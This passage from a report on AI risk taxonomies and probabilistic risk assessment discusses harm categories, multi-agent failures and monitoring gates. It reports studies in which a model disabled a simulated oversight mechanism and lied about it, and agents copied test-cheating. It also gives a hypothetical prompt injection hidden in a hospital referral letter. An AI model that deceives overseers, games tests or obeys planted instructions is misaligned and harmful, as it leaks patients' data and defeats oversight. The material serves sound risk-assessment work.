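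A taxonomy should divide "fake content" into fakes that deceive viewers and fakes that degrade the people they depict, because a label that identifies a video as AI-made can protect people only from being deceived. Even with labels, people in one study cited by Bengio and colleagues correctly identified only 21.6% of AI-made videos, up from 10.7% without them. When pupils use an app to make nude pictures of a classmate, the classmate is harmed even if everyone who sees the pictures knows they are fake. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% reported that someone had made fake intimate images of them.

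An app built to make such pictures is a narrow system whose harm is obvious from its purpose. With a general image generator, a request for such pictures is one of countless things a user might type, and the developer has to anticipate it in order to block it.

### Malfunction

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented, though nobody had meant any harm.

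A conventional legal search engine can miss a relevant case or rank a useless one first, but every case it returns exists, because it only retrieves documents from a database. Its entry in a list of harms can be as short as "misses or misranks a case". A general-purpose model can also make up the case, the judge and the quotation. Bengio and colleagues list other reliability problems, including basic reasoning errors, failures on unfamiliar inputs, and misuse of tools, such as an agent exposing a user's private picture by sending it to an outside service. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, although the models tested are now old.

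Agents make ordinary errors more serious because their output may take effect before anyone reads it. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but an agent's mistake may not be caught in time. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to delete files, which could over-interpret an instruction. The files would be gone before anyone saw the mistake.

Generality also makes many products more likely to fail together. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance a year of losing their software for a day. If the clinics use unrelated programs, about ten of them lose a day each year, usually at different times, and each can send urgent patients to a neighbour. If all the programs depend on one model, and only a fault in that model can stop them, all 1,000 clinics stop on the same day about once every 100 years. The average is still ten lost clinic-days a year,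 but no neighbour can take the patients. An assessor who records only the average failure rate will rate the two arrangements as equally risky, so the entry should also record what else depends on the same model.

### Loss of control

Operators can temporarily lose control even of narrow software. In August 2012, a faulty update to trading software at the American firm Knight Capital cost the firm about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes, before staff stopped the software. The software did nothing to keep itself running, so the entry for a system like that is "operators cannot stop it in time", and the main control is a working off switch.

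A general-purpose agent might resist being shut down. It would need the ability, the propensity and the opportunity, and the propensity can arise by accident. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and nothing in its training could have revealed the difference. In another laboratory test, a model told to achieve its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about what it had done. Because of that instruction, the test is weak evidence of what models do unprompted, but it shows that the model was capable of this behavior.

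In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored highly on the last of these criteria. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

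The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and one of its ratings already looks out of date. It rated the evidence for situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise a test, "weakly implausible". In the AI Security Institute's later tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 almost always considered that it might be in an evaluation.

An entry shouldn't be deleted just because its evidence is graded weak. As Uuk and colleagues point out, strong evidence may be impossible to get responsibly for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should release a model onto the open internet to test whether it can copy itself faster than people can delete the copies.

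Their review also describes Stix and colleagues' scale for loss of control, which can classify smaller events. A *deviation* does little damage and is easy to end, a *bounded* loss of control is severe but can be ended, and a *strict* one is severe and hard to end. The Medicare breach would count as a deviation, but a taxonomy that reserved "loss of control" for human extinction would omit it.

People can also lose control passively, by handing over decisions until nobody understands them well enough to intervene. The review leaves this out because it can happen without any system resisting people. It fits better under society-wide effects.

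### Interaction among many agents

Even very simple programs can cause trouble together. In 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers drove a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, to more than $23 million. One program charged about 0.998 times its rival's price, while the rival charged about 1.271 times the price of the first. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.998 × 1.271 ≈ 1.27

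and the price doubled about every three rounds. Anyone who had seen both rules could have predicted this. For a narrow system, the entry can name the other programs it exchanges data with and what happens if they react to each other.

Agents built on general-purpose models exchange code, plans, promises and excuses, so an assessor can't calculate the result from a formula. Several experiments published in late 2026 examined what happens when these agents interact.

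In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to trick the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and automatically labelled it "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

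The stated rule for acceptance accounted for some of the cheating. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do so. Examples of cheating also raised the rate. In an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, 44% of agents cheated when there were none and 96% when there was one.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. They may have learned a working method from the record. Warnings helped if they came before the cheat was accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted.

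Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to other teams, but they show that an agent's behaviour when it works alone can be a bad predictor of its behaviour among other agents.

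Teams can also do harm because no member takes responsibility for the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

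(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 a patient

so the agents had to choose between the patients and the budget. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower, on average, than those of the same model working alone. That is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. (The records were synthetic.)

The teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the models, those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The exact share is uncertain because another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts, but the effects of the remedies are consistent with this explanation. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change anyone's work. Group chats and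 mutual review did not reliably help.

The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on sepsis but the smallest on news, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the news results less well. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but their results are still a strong reason to test the actual team on its actual job, since neither the model's behaviour alone nor the team's behaviour on another task predicted the result.

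The agents in both of those studies shared a task, but agents that serve different people may have different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. It used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes.

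When researchers shared a computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams whose members could message each other achieved 30%, and teams whose members could not achieved 7%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Group orders failed because the agent placing the order often did so before one user's special request, such as eating early because of a medicine, had reached its context. The request was sent to that agent in at least 94% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the episodes without this change.

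A single coordinator isn't always better. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a coordinator without those instructions. One agent also can't always replace the team, because people who don't trust each other may refuse to share an agent.

Copies of a model can also interfere with each other because they reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. With a model called Sol, groups completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine agents received the same number in their prompts, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were distributed among the groups.

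These results suggest at least four entries: copied misconduct, safety that nobody is responsible for, conflict over shared resources, and identical choices. The EU code's propensities for collusion and poor coordination don't cover all of them. For example, an agent that copies a cheat from the record isn't colluding, because it has made no secret agreement, and its work may be perfectly coordinated with everyone else's.

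### Society-wide effects and the meanings of "systemic risk"

Some harms occur even when each user makes a reasonable choice and the software does what they want. For example, a study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%.

A narrow program can displace workers too, but the assessor can name the occupation and ask its members what they expect. General-purpose software affects many occupations at once. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies include tasks that AI could perform or assist with. This breadth matters because displaced workers usually move to related jobs. A translator replaced by a narrow translation program might take up copywriting, but a general-purpose model might replace copywriters as well.

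The early evidence on employment is mixed. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear effect on total employment, while others found declines among younger workers in the most exposed occupations. These studies date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't establish what effect much more capable agents will have.

People may also rely on the software's judgement in place of their own. A satnav can weaken its users' sense of direction, while a chatbot can also affect their ability to assess a contract or a medical claim. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking. If officials and managers come to depend on AI in the same way, the result could be passive loss of control.

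Bengio and colleagues call these effects "systemic risks", meaning risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The EU AI Act uses the same phrase for large-scale risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The same danger can therefore be systemic under one definition but not the other. A terrorist making a biological weapon with a model's help is a systemic risk under the EU's code, but Bengio and colleagues list it under malicious use. Job losses are one of their main systemic risks, but are not among the four that the EU code specifies. Bankers have long used the term for the risk that linked failures will collapse a whole financial system. When merging two lists, it helps to check which definition each one follows, or to use "society-wide" for the effects of widespread use.

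### Where the leading lists disagree

The EU code, published by the European Commission, is the most elaborate of the leading lists because it combines a list with a procedure. A company starts by looking for risks of five types: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then considers which are systemic. The essential characteristics are that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. Six more characteristics count towards a risk being systemic:

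- it increases with the model's capabilities
- it increases with the model's reach
- it can materialise faster than people can respond
- it can set off other risks
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage

The company's list includes four risks from the start: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

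*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses the Act's definition but has a much longer list. It draws on 86 documents, selected from 1,781, and groups the risks described in them into 13 categories, with 50 sources of risk. It records what the literature discusses without judging its plausibility.

The narrowest list comes from a 2023 review by McLean and colleagues of 16 articles on artificial general intelligence. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) summarises its six categories: a system removing itself from its owners' control, unsafe goals, unsafe development, poor ethics and values, inadequate management, and existential risks. Most of these are causes, but the last is a level of severity. The articles most often relied on philosophical discussion and had no standard terminology.

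The table shows which subjects have a heading or section of their own.

| Subject | Bengio and colleagues | EU code's four specified risks | Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | McLean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | yes | yes | yes, under warfare | no |
| Ordinary errors | yes | no | no | no |
| Job losses | yes | no | yes, under economy | no |
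| Discrimination | no | no | yes | no |
| Environment | no | no | yes | no |
| Concentration of power | no | no | yes | no |

Only loss of control appears in every column. This partly reflects the choice of lists, since a review of articles on artificial general intelligence was bound to include it.

Bengio and colleagues left discrimination and environmental damage out of the 2026 edition because they narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition covered both, along with privacy and copyright. They dropped these subjects partly to complement other work, including that of a United Nations panel, so the omission is not evidence that the risks have shrunk.

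The EU code lists all three disputed subjects as examples that a company should draw on when it looks for risks, but it doesn't specify any of them as a systemic risk. The legal test explains this well for discrimination. COMPAS showed that a simple program can discriminate too, so a company can argue that discrimination is not *specific* to highly capable models. It can make a similar argument about the environment, because any large data centre uses electricity and water. Both arguments are about which part of the law should cover a harm. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to Polish speakers harms them even if a simpler program could do the same.

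The code's treatment of concentration of power is harder to explain. A ruler or company that depends on thousands of employees has to keep their cooperation, and software that could do their work would remove that check. The danger grows with the software's capabilities and reach, could be very difficult to reverse, and would let a few people affect everyone else. Those are at least four of the code's six contributing characteristics, so concentration of power is about as strong a candidate as harmful manipulation. The drafters may have had less evidence or less agreement about it, but the code's criteria don't explain why the two risks are treated differently.

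A list of harms also depends on what its makers have read. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sets out separate taxonomies for research on AI ethics and on AI safety. The ethics categories, which include misinformation and unequal access to the benefits of AI, mainly concern what happens to people. The safety categories, which include attacks, badly specified systems and systems that pursue unintended goals, mainly concern what goes wrong in the software. Someone who reads only the ethics research or only the safety research will produce a list that looks complete to others in that field.

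For a builder, the 13 categories of Uuk and colleagues are the best starting point for listing large-scale harms, with two changes. "Governance", meaning failures of regulation and oversight, belongs with the sources of risk. "Irreversible change" works better as a label that can apply to any harm, as in the EU code. Because the list covers only large-scale risks, the builder also has to add ordinary errors, which most users of a general-purpose product will encounter first.

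## Linking entries into risk scenarios

Separate lists of sources and harms don't show which source leads to which harm. Pairing the EU code's 37 capabilities, propensities and affordances with the 13 categories of large-scale risk from Uuk and colleagues gives 481 combinations. An assessor can dismiss many of them quickly, but even a pair worth keeping, such as "access to email" and "loss of privacy", leaves out the steps in between. A *risk scenario* traces the path from a source to a harm one step at a time. A control could break the path at any step, and an assessor can try to estimate each step's probability.

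Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used *probabilistic risk assessment*. For a reactor, they trace the sequences of events that could damage the core and estimate how probable each one is. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply the method to general-purpose systems and provide a spreadsheet that guides assessors through it. They preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they chose breadth over depth.

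In a hypothetical example of the method, a hospital gives a general-purpose agent access to patient records, email and scheduling to answer referrals and book appointments. One danger is that somebody hides an instruction in a document the agent will read. For example, an attacker might add white text to the bottom of a referral letter, instructing the agent to send the patient's file to an outside address.

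### Searching for hazards one aspect at a time

An *aspect* is a characteristic of the system or of the world it affects. Wisakanto and colleagues sort aspects into four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge (such as expertise in biology or hacking), affordances, and impact domains, which are the areas of people's lives, society or nature where harm occurs. Each category divides into groups, groups into single aspects, aspects into clusters of hazards, and clusters into individual hazards. These are only examples, and assessors are supposed to add their own.

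Assessors go through the aspects in turn and use three techniques to find hazards:

- *Bottleneck analysis.* They imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level and hold the others fixed. For the hospital's email access, they would suppose that the agent can write to any address and attach any file.
- *Competence and incompetence.* They look for harm from the agent succeeding at something nobody wanted, such as getting around a limit on bookings, and from it failing at its job, such as booking the wrong date.
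- *Interactions.* They consider aspects in pairs. Reading letters from strangers is fairly harmless by itself, and so is access to records, but together they let a stranger steal a file.

The scheme has no separate category for propensities and lists misalignment among the mechanisms by which one step in a risk leads to the next. Adding the category would be better for agents, since the hospital's risk depends heavily on how readily its agent follows a planted instruction.

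The categories overlap on purpose, because the aim is to miss as little as possible. The overlap doesn't cause double counting, because the spreadsheet reports the highest risk level in each group of aspects instead of a sum. The drawback is that one scenario at level 3 gives the same headline result as fifty. A separate table shows the number of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

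### Tracing the path

Wisakanto and colleagues divide a pathway into six elements. One of their own examples is a poisoned document in a company's knowledge base, which later causes an agent to forward sensitive data. The hospital's version looks like this:

1. *Source aspect:* the agent can read incoming documents.
2. *Hazard next to the source:* an outsider can put instructions in a document.
3. *Intermediate step:* the agent reads the letter while handling a referral.
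4. *Propagation operator*, the mechanism that carries the risk onward: an attacker exploits the agent's weakness to crafted inputs.
5. *Hazard next to the harm:* the agent emails the file to a stranger.
6. *Terminal aspect:* the patient's privacy.

Assessors can trace the path forward from the source or backward from the harm. Working backward from "a stranger has the patient's file" also identifies causes such as a mistyped address or a stolen staff password, which a team that started from planted instructions might never consider.

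*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a simpler kind of pathway model, without numbers. It has one flowchart for each of six catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. Each flowchart runs from a hazard through an event to its consequences. In the biological example, a malicious person uses a design tool to create, produce and release a pathogen.

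These flowcharts are most useful for deciding where to put controls. A developer can limit the biological tool's capabilities, and a health service can prepare for a pandemic. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that does many jobs well. Most people want such AI, so Chin places most of the controls later in the path, for instance in society's support for people who lose their work.

The format suits some risks better than others. Environmental damage from data centres builds up without any single event, and under "event" for war between rival countries, Chin writes that almost anything could trigger it. Chin also describes each risk on seven dimensions, and some of the labels are doubtful. Biological weapons are labelled "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, but most victims of a released pathogen would be bystanders.

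A flowchart of the hospital's risk would show that the hospital could screen incoming letters, train the agent to ignore instructions in them, or have staff review outgoing email, but not whether the danger is likely enough to justify these measures.

### Putting numbers on the hospital's pathway

To estimate a pathway's probability, assessors multiply the probabilities of its steps, each on the condition that the earlier steps have happened:

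P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the agent handles 200,000 tasks a year and 1 in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. The agent follows 5% of these, and staff stop 80% of the resulting actions. (All the hospital's figures in this section are invented.)

- Tasks with a planted instruction: 200,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20
- Instructions the agent follows: 20 × 5% = 1
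- Harmful actions that staff miss: 1 × 20% = 0.2

The hospital should therefore expect 0.2 harmful actions a year, or one about every five years. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 18%.

The next question is how bad a harmful action would be. Wisakanto and colleagues use six severity levels, from at least one death or $10 million of damage up to 500 million deaths. They pair these with likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and a table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. If 1 in 100 harmful actions leads to a death, perhaps because the agent cancels an urgent operation, the probability is

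0.2 × 1% = 0.002 a year

or 1 in 500. At the lowest severity level, that gives a risk level of 3.

A single leaked file would fall below the lowest level of the severity scale. That threshold is reasonable for comparing dangers to society, but it doesn't help a hospital's privacy officer, so the hospital would need its own scale. Anyone who copies the published scale should also check it for errors. Its fourth level of severity has 12 million people out of work for a year or more, while the fifth, which is supposed to be worse, has only 15,000.

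### How certain the estimate is

The hospital can measure some of these inputs. For example, it could give the agent 100 test letters with planted instructions and count how many the agent obeys. If the agent obeys 5, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if the other inputs were exactly right, the estimate would then range from 0.07 to 0.45 harmful actions a year. The chance of a death would range from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 220 a year, so the risk level could be 2 or 3.

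The share of tasks that contain a planted instruction is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what attackers decide to do. If they learn that the hospital's agent is easy to fool, they might send ten times as many letters. The hospital would then expect 2 harmful actions a year instead of 0.2, even though the agent had not changed.

Wisakanto and colleagues deal with such uncertainty partly by using wide bands and partly by requiring assessors to record, for each pathway, their evidence, their assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. When assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates. They don't have to agree, and the highest remaining estimate goes into the report.

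Taking the highest estimate guards against complacency, but a team of ten will then tend to report more risk than a team of two, simply because it has more estimates to choose from. Two assessments are comparable only if teams of similar size and expertise carried them out.

### If the steps are not independent

The 80% in the calculation is the share of harmful actions that staff stop. Suppose the hospital got that figure from a drill in which staff reviewed the actions requested by all 20 planted instructions, as if the agent had carried them out. The figure would then be misleading if the instructions that fool the agent are also the ones that fool people.

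| Type of instruction | Number a year | Agent follows | Staff would stop | Harmful actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 16 | 0% | 95% | 0 |
| Well disguised | 4 | 25% | 20% | 0.8 |

On average, the agent still follows 1 instruction in 20, and staff in the drill still stop 16 actions out of 20. But the one instruction it follows is always a disguised one, which staff usually miss, so the hospital should expect 0.8 harmful actions a year, four times the first estimate.

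Multiplying the steps was reasonable, but the hospital used the share of all requested actions that staff would stop. It needed the share they would stop among the actions its agent would actually take. It could measure this by running the drill only with instructions that had already fooled the agent.

An experiment with real agents found dependence of about this size. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, had one agent start a computing task in a test environment and a second agent continue it, 1,600 times. The first agent broke the environment's rules in 16.9% of runs and the second in 11.5%. Both broke the rules in 8.5% of runs, compared with about 2% if their violations had been independent. This is probably in part because some tasks were more likely to lead to violations than others.

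Dependence between failures can raise or lower the risk of harm. Assuming independence understates the risk if harm requires two failures, as when the agent obeys an instruction and staff then miss the result, but overstates it if either failure alone is enough. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, independence would imply that at least one agent broke the rules in about 26% of runs, but the actual figure was about 20%.

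Testing each agent separately can give a wrong estimate of how often an agent breaks the rules after taking over from another. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of runs when it took over from the first, but in 17.8% when it did the same tasks from a clean start. Starting it from a saved copy of the first agent's work gave a much closer estimate, about 11.8%.

### If the agent gets a new tool

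Suppose the hospital gives the agent a web browser so that it can look up other clinics. Web pages can also contain planted instructions, and the agent encounters 40 of these a year in addition to the 20 in letters. It follows 5% of those on web pages, or 2 a year. One leads to an email, which staff review as before, and the other makes the agent send the patient's data through the browser, which nobody reviews.

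- From letters, as before: 0.2
- From web pages, by email: 1 × 20% = 0.2
- From web pages, by browser: 1 × 100% = 1

The total is now 1.4 harmful actions a year, seven times as many as before. The browser brought in more planted instructions, but most of the increase comes from the route that avoids the staff's review. A hospital that updated only the number of planted instructions would estimate 0.6 harmful actions a year.

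METR's template calls for a new assessment when affordances change materially. That leaves open how much of the old evidence still counts, which is the subject of *AGENT-RISK*. The method starts from the logs that a company already has. An assessor replays each logged task up to the first point where the changed system would have acted differently, with three possible results:

- It never acts differently, so the logged outcome stands.
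- It stops the task. The company has to decide in advance how to count a stopped task, for instance as a failure that causes no further harm.
- It does something different and the agent carries on. The log can't show what would have happened next, so the company has to rerun the task from that point or accept a range of possible answers.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on a log of 7,200 tasks. They wanted to evaluate two "gates", which refuse commands that a monitoring program scores as too risky and then let the agent try again. They would approve a gate if the agent broke the rules in at most 25% of tasks and succeeded in at least 37%, after allowing for sampling error.

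| Share of tasks with a violation | First gate | Second, stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| After rerunning the interrupted tasks | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| In a live trial | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case, because both ranges include 25%. Rerunning only the tasks that each gate would have interrupted led to the same decisions as the live trial, which were to reject the first gate and approve the second. With the log already available, the reruns took about half as many agent calls as a live trial large enough to reach both decisions reliably.

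The hospital could use its logs in this way to judge a rule that stops any task in which the agent tries to email a patient's file to an unknown address. Logs are much less useful for judging the browser. Replaying them works only if the agent behaves as before until the change takes effect, but the hospital has to tell the agent about the browser at the start, which may change its behavior from then on. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned a gate in the agent's instructions, the gate stopped 181 of 400 tasks, compared with 153 when they didn't. When they replaced the model with a newer one, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged tasks, so the log couldn't be used to judge its risk.

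The results come from two test environments and one family of fairly small models, and none of the agents was trying to evade oversight. The method is much narrower than probabilistic risk assessment because it estimates harms the company has already defined. Within those limits, it is the best tested of the three approaches. The 2025 paper on probabilistic risk assessment contains no complete assessment of a real system, so there is little evidence yet that two teams using its method would reach similar results.

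Logs for any agent should record when each violation happened. On another set of 300 tasks, Zhao and colleagues could use this timing to show that a gate would keep violations to 6.4% or less. Without it, they could guarantee only 15.9% or less, because they couldn't tell a violation that happened before the gate stopped the task from one the gate would have prevented. The hospital should therefore log when its agent opened and sent each file, not just whether something went wrong that day.

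### If nobody listed the pathway

Suppose the original agent, without a browser, sometimes confuses two patients who have the same name and emails one of them the other's results, with no attacker involved. This happens in 1 task in 50,000, or 4 times a year. Staff catch half of the cases, which leaves 2 harmful actions a year, ten times as many as the planted instructions cause.

If the pathway isn't on the list, the hospital's estimate stays at 0.2 when the true total is 2.2. Being cautious about the listed pathway doesn't close the gap. The hospital could double the number of planted instructions, the share the agent follows and the share that staff miss, and it would still get only

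40 × 10% × 40% = 1.6

An assessor who asked how the agent might fail at its ordinary work would have had a good chance of finding this pathway. But no such question can guarantee a complete list, and leaving a pathway out of the total treats its risk as zero. The result is therefore best reported as "0.2 harmful actions a year from planted instructions in letters", not as the agent's overall risk.

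### Whether the numbers are worth having

Wisakanto and colleagues concede much of the case against numerical estimates. People are bad at telling very small probabilities apart, and nobody can check an estimate for an event that has never happened. The examples in the spreadsheet may focus assessors on familiar dangers, and an assessor whose income depends on the developer has a reason to choose a low band. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no established theory from which to calculate the answer.

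The argument for estimating risk anyway is that decisions can't wait. A company that releases a model without an estimate has still judged the risk acceptable, but outsiders can't see its reasoning. When the steps are written down, a critic can challenge a specific number, such as the 80% in the hospital's drill. Wisakanto and colleagues add that even a very rough probability is useful for the largest catastrophes, because an enormous loss can matter more than a small one even when it is much less likely.

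This is convincing for the hospital, which can test its agent and correct the estimate as incidents occur, but less so for catastrophes. In the published table, a harm that kills 3.5 million people gets a risk level of 4 if its probability is 1 in 100 million and 0 if it is below 1 in a trillion, with no band in between. The assessor's most important decision is therefore whether the scenario is extremely unlikely or practically impossible, and usually no test can settle that. For such risks, leaving out probabilities loses little information, and flowcharts without them, like Chin's, still show where controls could go.

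### The agent and the X-ray classifier

The same hospital also runs the X-ray software described earlier, which in that example misses 5 patients and raises 990 false alarms per 10,000 scans. The table compares what the hospital can count for each system.

| Question | X-ray classifier | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| How often is it wrong? | Can count, once the patients' diagnoses are known | Can count for one chosen task or known attack, but there is no meaningful overall rate |
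| How often do staff catch its errors? | Can count for patients with a later diagnosis | Can count in drills, but a new tool may bypass the staff |
| What would a new version do? | Can count by running old scans through it | Usually needs new runs, because old logs settle little |
| How often will outsiders try to fool it? | Can't count in advance, but they can do so only through the images | Can't count in advance, and any letter, email or web page could be an attempt |
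| How many pathways are missing from the list? | Can't count, but the single task limits them | Can't count, and each new use or tool may add more |

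## Testing whether the taxonomy is complete

The builder of a hazard list can find some of its gaps by comparing it with something made separately, such as another taxonomy, a set of incidents, a second coder's judgement or published tests. Reading the list alone does not show what is missing. If two teams have listed hazards independently, comparing their lists can also give an estimate of how many hazards both teams missed.

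### Complete by construction or by listing

A taxonomy that sorts harms into "intended" and "unintended" is always complete, because every harm is one or the other. But a hospital would learn almost nothing from it about its new AI agent. Adding an "other" category makes any list complete in the same way, and is just as uninformative.

A taxonomy is complete by listing if its entries are specific and none is missing. For example, the entry "The agent emails test results to another patient with the same name" is specific enough to test for and prevent. But its builder can never prove that the list is complete, because the next incident may be one that nobody thought of.

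Abstract categories can still help someone building a taxonomy find specific entries. Koessler and Schuett reproduce a grid in which researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. The grid sorts them by the source of the misalignment (flawed feedback during training, a wrong goal learned despite correct feedback, or both) and by the path to catastrophe (a system seeking power or several systems interacting). Two of the six cells were empty, both for interacting systems, which gives anyone extending the list two places to look.

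A list of risks can come close to complete for a narrow system. Software that checks X-rays for 12 findings can make 24 kinds of error, since it can miss each finding or report it when it is absent. An assessor can confirm that all 24 are on the list. Hazards outside the software, such as a radiologist who stops checking its results, are harder to foresee. But they all concern one task in one department, and a team that applies HAZOP's guidewords to every part of the design will eventually finish.

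The hospital's general-purpose agent has no such set of possible errors to check the list against, and each new tool or use can add more errors. An assessor can show at most that the list covers the known hazards of one version of the agent, with stated tools and uses.

### Comparison with other taxonomies

The quickest check is to compare the taxonomy with the risks other people have listed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository, which has at least 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, is a good place to start. For an earlier version with 65 frameworks, Slattery and colleagues counted how many of the repository's 24 subdomains each framework mentioned. The average framework mentioned 8, or a third. The narrowest mentioned one and the broadest 19, which is 79% (the paper misprints it as 70%).

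A taxonomy of privacy risks ought to be narrow, so low coverage isn't always a fault. But a company that uses a typical published framework as its complete list of risks would miss about 16 of the 24 subdomains.

The gaps are also very uneven. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents and loss of privacy in 59%, while only 17% mention software that works less well for some groups and only 5% mention risks from interacting agents. Suppose a builder checks a draft against ten of these frameworks, chosen at random. The chance that none of them mentions privacy is far below 1%. For interacting agents it is

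0.95^10 ≈ 60%

Reading more taxonomies mostly confirms the common entries. It is better to look up the rarest entries first, particularly as recent experiments on teams of agents suggest that one of these matters.

The classification used to test a taxonomy can also have gaps. The MIT classification had 23 subdomains before it gained one on interacting agents. Until then, a taxonomy that matched all 23 would have scored 100% even if it had no entry on interacting agents.

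Builders also have to start from the other framework's categories when they compare it with their own taxonomy, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain. If they start from their own categories, they won't find any they forgot. The Eticas team started from the twelve risk areas in a profile of generative AI from NIST, the US standards institute. Their taxonomy covered seven directly and four in part, but had no place for intellectual property. They reported this gap instead of stretching a category to cover it. Eticas was assessing its own taxonomy, but a customer can act on a named gap by using another framework for copyright.

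### Sorting real incidents

Other taxonomies may all have missed the same hazard, so a builder should also try to place real incidents in the taxonomy. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used both real and imagined cases to build a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had GPT-4o mini suggest up to five ways an agent could cause trouble in each, which produced 8,356 scenarios. They added 11 failures from an experiment with live agents and 222 workplace incidents from three public databases.

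They then tried to fit every case into an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks. They set aside the cases that didn't fit, looked for themes among them, and added categories or subcategories. The finished taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

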